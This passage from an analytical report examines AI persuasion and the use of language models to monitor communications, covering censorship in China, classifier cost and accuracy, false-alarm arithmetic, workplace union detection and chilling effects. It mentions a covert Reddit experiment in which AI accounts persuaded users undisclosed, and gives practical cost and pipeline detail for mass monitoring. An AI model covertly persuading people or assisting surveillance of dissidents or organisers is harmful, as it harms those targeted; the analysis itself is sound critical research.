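This is weak evidence about chatbots. The adverts were one-way messages, which lack the main advantages that models showed in the trials, and many other things can affect an election or make a poll inaccurate. The test could also detect only a large effect. Texting a million voters would persuade about 680 of them, given the reply rate above and the invented 4%. No poll could detect a change that small, although it could decide a very close race.

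Tadepalli's evidence on foreign operations is out of date. It relies on OpenAI's first report, in which no operation scored above 2, and leaves out the scores of 4 and 5 that OpenAI published a month before Tadepalli's work appeared. The newer scores weaken the claim that such operations never reach real audiences, but they do not show that AI persuaded those audiences.

Linch, writing for the research group Forethought, gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, and places current AI between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships and capturing attention. The text trials did not test those skills, so this judgement is compatible with the models' lead over champion debaters. But Linch thinks experiments may understate what models can do, because researchers work under practical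 and ethical limits. The Zurich team ignored some of those limits, and its accounts did very well.

The main reply to the sceptics is that a successful covert operation would leave little evidence. Members of the Reddit forum, for example, learned of the experiment there only because the researchers disclosed it. The public record consists of operations that somebody caught, and the least competent are probably the easiest to catch. But this argument could explain away any lack of evidence. It is more plausible that an operation swayed a small forum or a local race unnoticed than that it shifted national opinion, because a national shift would probably show up in surveys even if nobody knew the cause.

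Adoption is also recent. Most of the models that beat expert persuaders date from 2025 and 2026, and campaigns were still experimenting with AI texting in the midterms. Better targeting or more natural openings might raise reply rates. But voters could learn to ignore such texts as they become common, so the first campaigns to use them may have had the best results.

The argument about attention applies mainly to outsiders who have to find an audience. Millions of people already ask chatbots questions every day, and a company that slanted its assistant's answers would pay nothing extra to reach them. We therefore can't judge how much influence such a company could have from the low reply rates of 2026.

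## Monitoring people's communications

Monitoring uses what people already write to one another, so unlike an influence campaign, it doesn't depend on getting people to read its messages. Software reads their posts, emails or chats and flags some of them, and somebody acts on the flags, for example by deleting a post, dismissing an employee or questioning a suspect. Governments and companies monitored people long before language models existed, so a model adds only what it can do beyond the older tools.

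### What a model adds to keywords and classifiers

The simplest tool is a list of banned words, which is cheap but can't distinguish a call to protest from a news report about a protest. People can also evade it with a nickname or a deliberate misspelling. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes documented cases of censorship caused by matching keywords out of context.

A trained classifier is more flexible. Developers give it messages that people have already labelled, and it learns which patterns of words go with each label. Ze, Hu and Prodani (2025), in *A Classification System Approach in Predicting Chinese Censorship*, tested several methods of predicting which posts on the Chinese social network Weibo the censors would remove. A fine-tuned version of BERT, an older and much smaller language model, did best. But a classifier handles only the categories in its training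 data. If a censor's interest shifts from corruption to unpaid wages, somebody has to label new examples and retrain it.

A large language model can take the new rule as an instruction in ordinary language. It can also use the surrounding conversation to help interpret slang, irony and allusion. TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* describes an item in a leaked Chinese censorship dataset that uses the idiom "When the tree falls, the monkeys scatter" to comment on how power fades. A keyword filter would find no forbidden word in it.

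The same model can work in many languages, though not equally well. It can also summarise one person's record, infer their traits or link their accounts. The prison administration of Fujian province in China has announced that it uses the open model DeepSeek to combine prisoners' communication records, family background and risk assessments, according to *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank.

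*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) tested how much classification can improve through better instructions alone. Three people and 13 models looked for one political concept in the same 100 texts. With a vague definition, the people agreed with one another only slightly (0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). With a clearer one, their agreement rose to 0.64, and several models' agreement with them reached 0.54 to 0.64 without retraining. Two small models did worse, perhaps because they could not follow the longer instructions.

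### From collection to a decision

The operator must first obtain the messages. A platform or an employer already has them, while an outsider has to copy public posts, buy data or intercept traffic. Software passes each message to a classifier or a language model, which returns a label or a score, and the operator chooses the score that triggers a flag. A lower threshold flags more targets but also more innocent people. The software may then add up the flags on each account and have a language model summarise the account's history. Finally, a person decides what to do, or software applies a preset rule.

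The Chinese search company Baidu sells a system of this kind. According to Ryan and colleagues, the software blocks a post, limits its spread or queues it for review, depending on its score. Human reviewers handle satire, coded speech and other cases that depend on context, and Baidu uses their decisions to train the software further. Ryan and colleagues also looked at more than 100 advertisements for content reviewers in China. Employers asked for political judgement even in junior jobs, which most often paid 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840). AI evidently handles much of the volume of this work, but people still make some of the decisions.

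A human reviewer protects people from the software's mistakes only if the reviewer has the time and authority to overrule it. In Xinjiang, police used a platform that wrongly classified some residents as high-risk, and they had orders to follow its output without question. Early versions of the platform predate today's language models, but a junior officer might find a model's fluent summary of someone's record just as hard to challenge.

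### Accuracy and cost

Recent models classify political text about as consistently as people do. Nakamura and colleagues repeated tasks from 14 political science studies, such as spotting negative campaigning or mentions of gun control. In the seven tasks where the human coders agreed most, their average agreement was 0.61, and the models' agreement with them ranged from 0.47 to 0.64, excluding one old, small model. In the other seven, the coders' average agreement was 0.28, and the models' agreement with them ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. The researchers did the human coding themselves and had not practised or discussed hard cases, so a trained team would probably agree more. Because the study measured agreement rather than accuracy, an operator couldn't use these figures to work out what share of targets a model would miss.

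*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) measured the cost of classifying posts with language models. In the study, 59 mostly cheap models sorted 1,000 invented English posts about academic research into five types, including sincere praise and sarcastic criticism. The best model matched the reference label 99.8% of the time and cost $5.10 per 50,000 posts. Several others scored above 97% for less than $2. A person who judged 200 posts an hour would need 250 hours to classify 50,000.

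Sarcasm was by far the hardest category. In the half of the test that covered all five types, the models recognised an average of 52% of the sarcastic posts. The other half contained only sarcastic posts that GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT, had misclassified. Llama 3.2 3B, which can run on an ordinary computer, recognised 4% of these, but several cheap commercial models recognised them all. Sarcasm therefore gives people much less protection than it did a few years ago. But Haman kept only posts that three leading models classified the same way, so the test left out ambiguous ones.

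Real posts are harder to classify. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 0.29% of tweets were hateful, based on native speakers' labels of 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022. GPT-5.1 found a large share of the hateful tweets only by wrongly flagging many others. The specialised classifiers had the same problem at every threshold, because much merely rude or aggressive language resembles hate speech. They also flagged tweets that quoted hate speech without endorsing it, which could include complaints from its victims.

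The scores still helped to decide what people should read first. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. In a million tweets, a reviewer who read only the 32,000 with the highest scores would find about 1,450 of the 2,900 hateful ones. About one in every 22 tweets they read would be hateful, compared with one in 345 without the scores. These figures are for hate speech, not political dissent, but the arithmetic is similar for anyone searching for a rare kind of message.

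Sorting messages with a language model costs far less than having people review them. Tonneau and colleagues collected 375 million public tweets from one day, and at the prices Haman reports, the leading cheap models could classify them all for between about $9,000 and $38,000. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that using human reviewers to prevent 80% of people's exposure to hateful tweets in eight languages would cost 7.9% of Twitter's global revenue, although they assumed an unusually thorough review.

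### Languages and groups

Accuracy also varies by language. The systems that Tonneau and colleagues tested did particularly badly in non-European languages. About 1,000 moderators could prevent much of the exposure to hateful tweets in German, but Arabic would need at least ten times as many, because of both the number of tweets and the weaker detection. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes similar variation across 15 African languages. Text that mixes languages, or writes one language in another's script, is also a problem because resources for each separate language don't cover it.

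Models built for particular languages sometimes work better than general ones. *LionGuard 2* (2025) describes an earlier small classifier, built for Singapore's mixture of languages, that outperformed systems based on large language models. In China, according to Ryan and colleagues, DeepSeek and most other commercial models are weak in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. Companies have little commercial reason to improve them, so the state is funding models in those languages, partly to monitor what their speakers write.

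A model that performs poorly in a language can let some speakers escape notice and lead to false accusations against others. Its errors may also depend on the speaker. Haman cites earlier research on interviews, which found that models' mistakes varied with characteristics of the people interviewed. A monitoring system with that flaw could flag one group more often than another for similar remarks.

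### When targets are rare

Most flags are wrong when few of the people screened are targets, as in bulk searches for the owners of anonymous accounts. Suppose a government screens 10 million people for 1,000 targets with a system that flags 95% of the targets and 1% of everyone else. The system flags 950 targets and about 100,000 other people, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct.

A second check of the flagged people can remove most of the false alarms, but only if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. The table assumes that both checks have the same error rates and that the government pursues only people flagged by both.

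| Checks | Targets flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 950 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| Two, with independent errors | 903 | 1,000 | 47% |
| Two, with errors correlated at 0.39 | 921 | 39,700 | 2% |

If the two checks' errors are independent, the second check catches 95% of the 950 targets and wrongly confirms 1% of the 99,990 others. The last row uses a correlation between language models that Kohli (2026) measured in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*.

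These calculations treat each person as one case. If a system checks each message instead, a person's risk of a false alarm grows with the number of messages they send. If each harmless message has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, someone who sends 100 of them has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once.

A large number of false alarms may not stop a determined government. Reviewing everyone the single check flagged would take about 25,000 hours at 15 minutes per person, or roughly two working weeks for a team of 300. A government that can pay such a team, or is willing to punish innocent people, may accept a hit rate below 1%.

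### Why a second model is a weak check

Two checks make independent errors if the second is no more likely to flag an innocent person the first one flagged than an innocent person the first one cleared. Two models seldom meet this condition. They read the same ambiguous message, usually under the same instructions, and were trained on similar text, so a message that misleads one is likely to mislead the other.

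Kohli tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human raters had chosen. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs, although fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli converts the overlap into a number of effective votes:

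*effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)*

Here *k* is the number of models and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the formula gives 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the total above 2.6.

The same correlation gives the last row of the table above. If each check wrongly flags a share *e* of innocent people, the share that both wrongly flag is:

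*share wrongly flagged by both = e² + φe(1 − e)*

With an error rate *e* of 1% and a correlation *φ* of 0.39, the result is about 0.4%, or 40,000 people rather than 1,000. This is only an illustration, because Kohli's models were wrong about a third of the time on a different task, and the correlation could be higher or lower for rare errors in real messages.

Choosing better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more of their errors when they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models also made nearly all the errors that a different kind of automated judge made confidently.

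A human reviewer is probably a better second check, since Kohli's measure gives 5.8 effective votes for human raters on the same sentences. But people and models find some of the same texts difficult. In the more reliable half of the tasks that Nakamura and colleagues repeated, average agreement between a model and a human coder was about 0.89 on texts where the other two coders agreed and 0.66 on texts where they didn't. A check is more likely to be independent if it uses different evidence, for example by finding out whether a supposed meeting took place rather than rereading the message about it.

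### Proposals, purchases and working systems

There is more evidence that people want to monitor others with language models than that such systems work well. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes two proposals. One ChatGPT user wanted promotional material and project plans for a "probe" that would scan six social media platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content, supposedly for a government client. Another, probably connected to a Chinese government body, wanted help with a proposal for a tool that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people linked to the Uyghur minority. Neither user had ChatGPT do the monitoring, and OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had used either tool.

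In an earlier case, the tool was closer to a finished product. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes users who had ChatGPT write sales pitches and debug code for a social media monitoring tool that ran on other developers' models. Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) reports that the tool's creators claimed it had sent reports of protests to Chinese security services. They may have exaggerated its use, since they were trying to sell it. OpenAI banned the accounts under a policy against communications surveillance.

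OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives a fuller account, based on one user whom the company links to Chinese law enforcement. The user had ChatGPT polish reports on operations against critics of the government. The reports described AI as a regular part of monitoring and profiling, and mentioned 300 staff in one province and trials of the open models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. One report described the arrest and interrogation of a young woman suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet, but nothing in OpenAI's account indicates that a model led the police to her. OpenAI found online activity that matched some of the reports but could not confirm the claims about AI.

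Purchases and official announcements are stronger evidence of intent. Ryan and colleagues found a September 2025 notice in which the Tibet branch of China Mobile, a telephone company, sought a contractor to move a Tibetan-language model to new servers. A state-funded laboratory in Beijing is developing models in four minority languages, and its stated goal is to build a platform that tracks public opinion and gives early warnings. Many local police forces announced in 2025 that they had adopted DeepSeek. One, in Gansu province, described using it with video and sensor data to analyse suspects' movements. None of this shows how accurate the systems are or how often officers act on their output.

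The leaked dataset that TechCrunch examined suggests that somebody had at least begun to build such a system. It contained 133,000 items, the latest from December 2024, with instructions for a language model to give top priority to sensitive political, social and military topics, including labour disputes and political satire. The content fell into 38 categories, according to Global Voices (2025). A security researcher found the data on an unsecured server, but nobody knows who built the system, whether it was used or how well it worked.

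The best evidence of working systems concerns censorship on Chinese platforms. Ryan and colleagues conclude that AI now does much of this censorship, scanning posts and deleting banned material within seconds. They rely partly on companies' descriptions of their own products. They also count older classifiers as AI, so it is unclear how much large language models contribute.

*China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a case that shows filtering extends to private messages. In September 2025, a microphone caught China's leader Xi Jinping and Russia's president Vladimir Putin discussing immortality. A user of the messaging app WeChat joked about it to a colleague, who never received the message. Another user tested the same phrase and found that WeChat blocked it too. However, a keyword list would have been enough to block a fixed phrase, without a language model.

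A dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department concerned the permitted uses of Anthropic's model Claude, not a known monitoring system. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In February 2026, the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction in March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026). In August, she ruled that the department had illegally punished the company for its criticism, according to Fortune (2026). Observers then expected the government to appeal, and Anthropic was still fighting a separate designation under another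 law.

The dispute shows that a supplier's terms can limit what a government does with a particular model, and that a government may resist those limits. Such terms offer less protection when an agency can run an open model on its own computers. The dispute does not show that the department was using Claude to monitor Americans or planned to do so.

### Monitoring at work

An employer has two advantages over a government that searches a whole population. It often already holds its employees' messages, and the people it is looking for may not be rare. Suppose 50 people in a company of 1,000 are discussing a union. A system with the same error rates as before would correctly flag about 48 of them and wrongly flag about 10 other employees, so more than 80% of its flags would be correct.

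Classifying employees' messages would also be cheap. If 1,000 employees each wrote 50 short messages a day for 250 working days, classifying all 12.5 million would cost roughly $300 to $1,300 a year at the prices Haman reports. Reading whole conversations for context would cost more.

Ryan and colleagues describe a product from Tencent, the owner of WeChat, that can scan group chats, internal announcements and nicknames on office platforms for prohibited content. This extends state censorship into the workplace. Employers could use similar software for a different purpose, finding union organisers. The description comes from material about the product, so it doesn't show how many employers use it, how accurate it is or whether anyone has lost a job because of it.

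### Whether being watched changes what people say

Monitoring can also control people it never catches, if they keep quiet because they fear being caught. Their decision depends on how much speaking increases the risk. In the example with 10 million people, speaking raises a person's chance of being flagged from 1% to 95%, so the system can be a strong deterrent even though almost all its flags are wrong. But if reviewers have time for only one flag in 20, chosen at random, a person who speaks has less than a 5% chance of facing consequences. People also respond to what they believe about the system, so a false rumour that a model reads every message might silence them.

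Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, argues that Chinese internet users censor themselves and rely on puns, homophones and other coded language. This leaves censors with less open dissent to train their software on, a difficulty scholars call the "authoritarian data problem". Coded language is a sign that monitoring changes how people write, but it also lets them keep expressing forbidden ideas. Law doesn't measure how much people leave unsaid.

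The data problem may be smaller for language models than for older classifiers, because language models need fewer labelled examples and can learn about dissent from uncensored text published abroad. Law replies that political language on foreign platforms often differs from the coded language people use inside China. A new pun known only to a small group would still be hard for any model to interpret, but a widely used pun would soon appear in text that a censor can collect.

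Other evidence is indirect. When Radway and colleagues showed people what a model had inferred from their phone data, they became less willing to share such data, but this was a stated privacy preference, not a change in what they said to others. The user in OpenAI's 2026 case claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up. But those people had faced harassment as well as monitoring, and several of the accounts the user named as targets were still active in November 2025.

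No study appears to measure how much control an operator gains by monitoring people with a language model instead of older tools. Researchers could randomly assign forum members to be told that a keyword filter, a language model or nobody would check their posts, and then compare what they wrote. They could also vary which system actually checked the posts, to separate the effect of the model's accuracy from the effect of people's beliefs about it. Researchers would still learn little about people who risk losing their job or being arrested, because they could not ethically expose participants to such threats.
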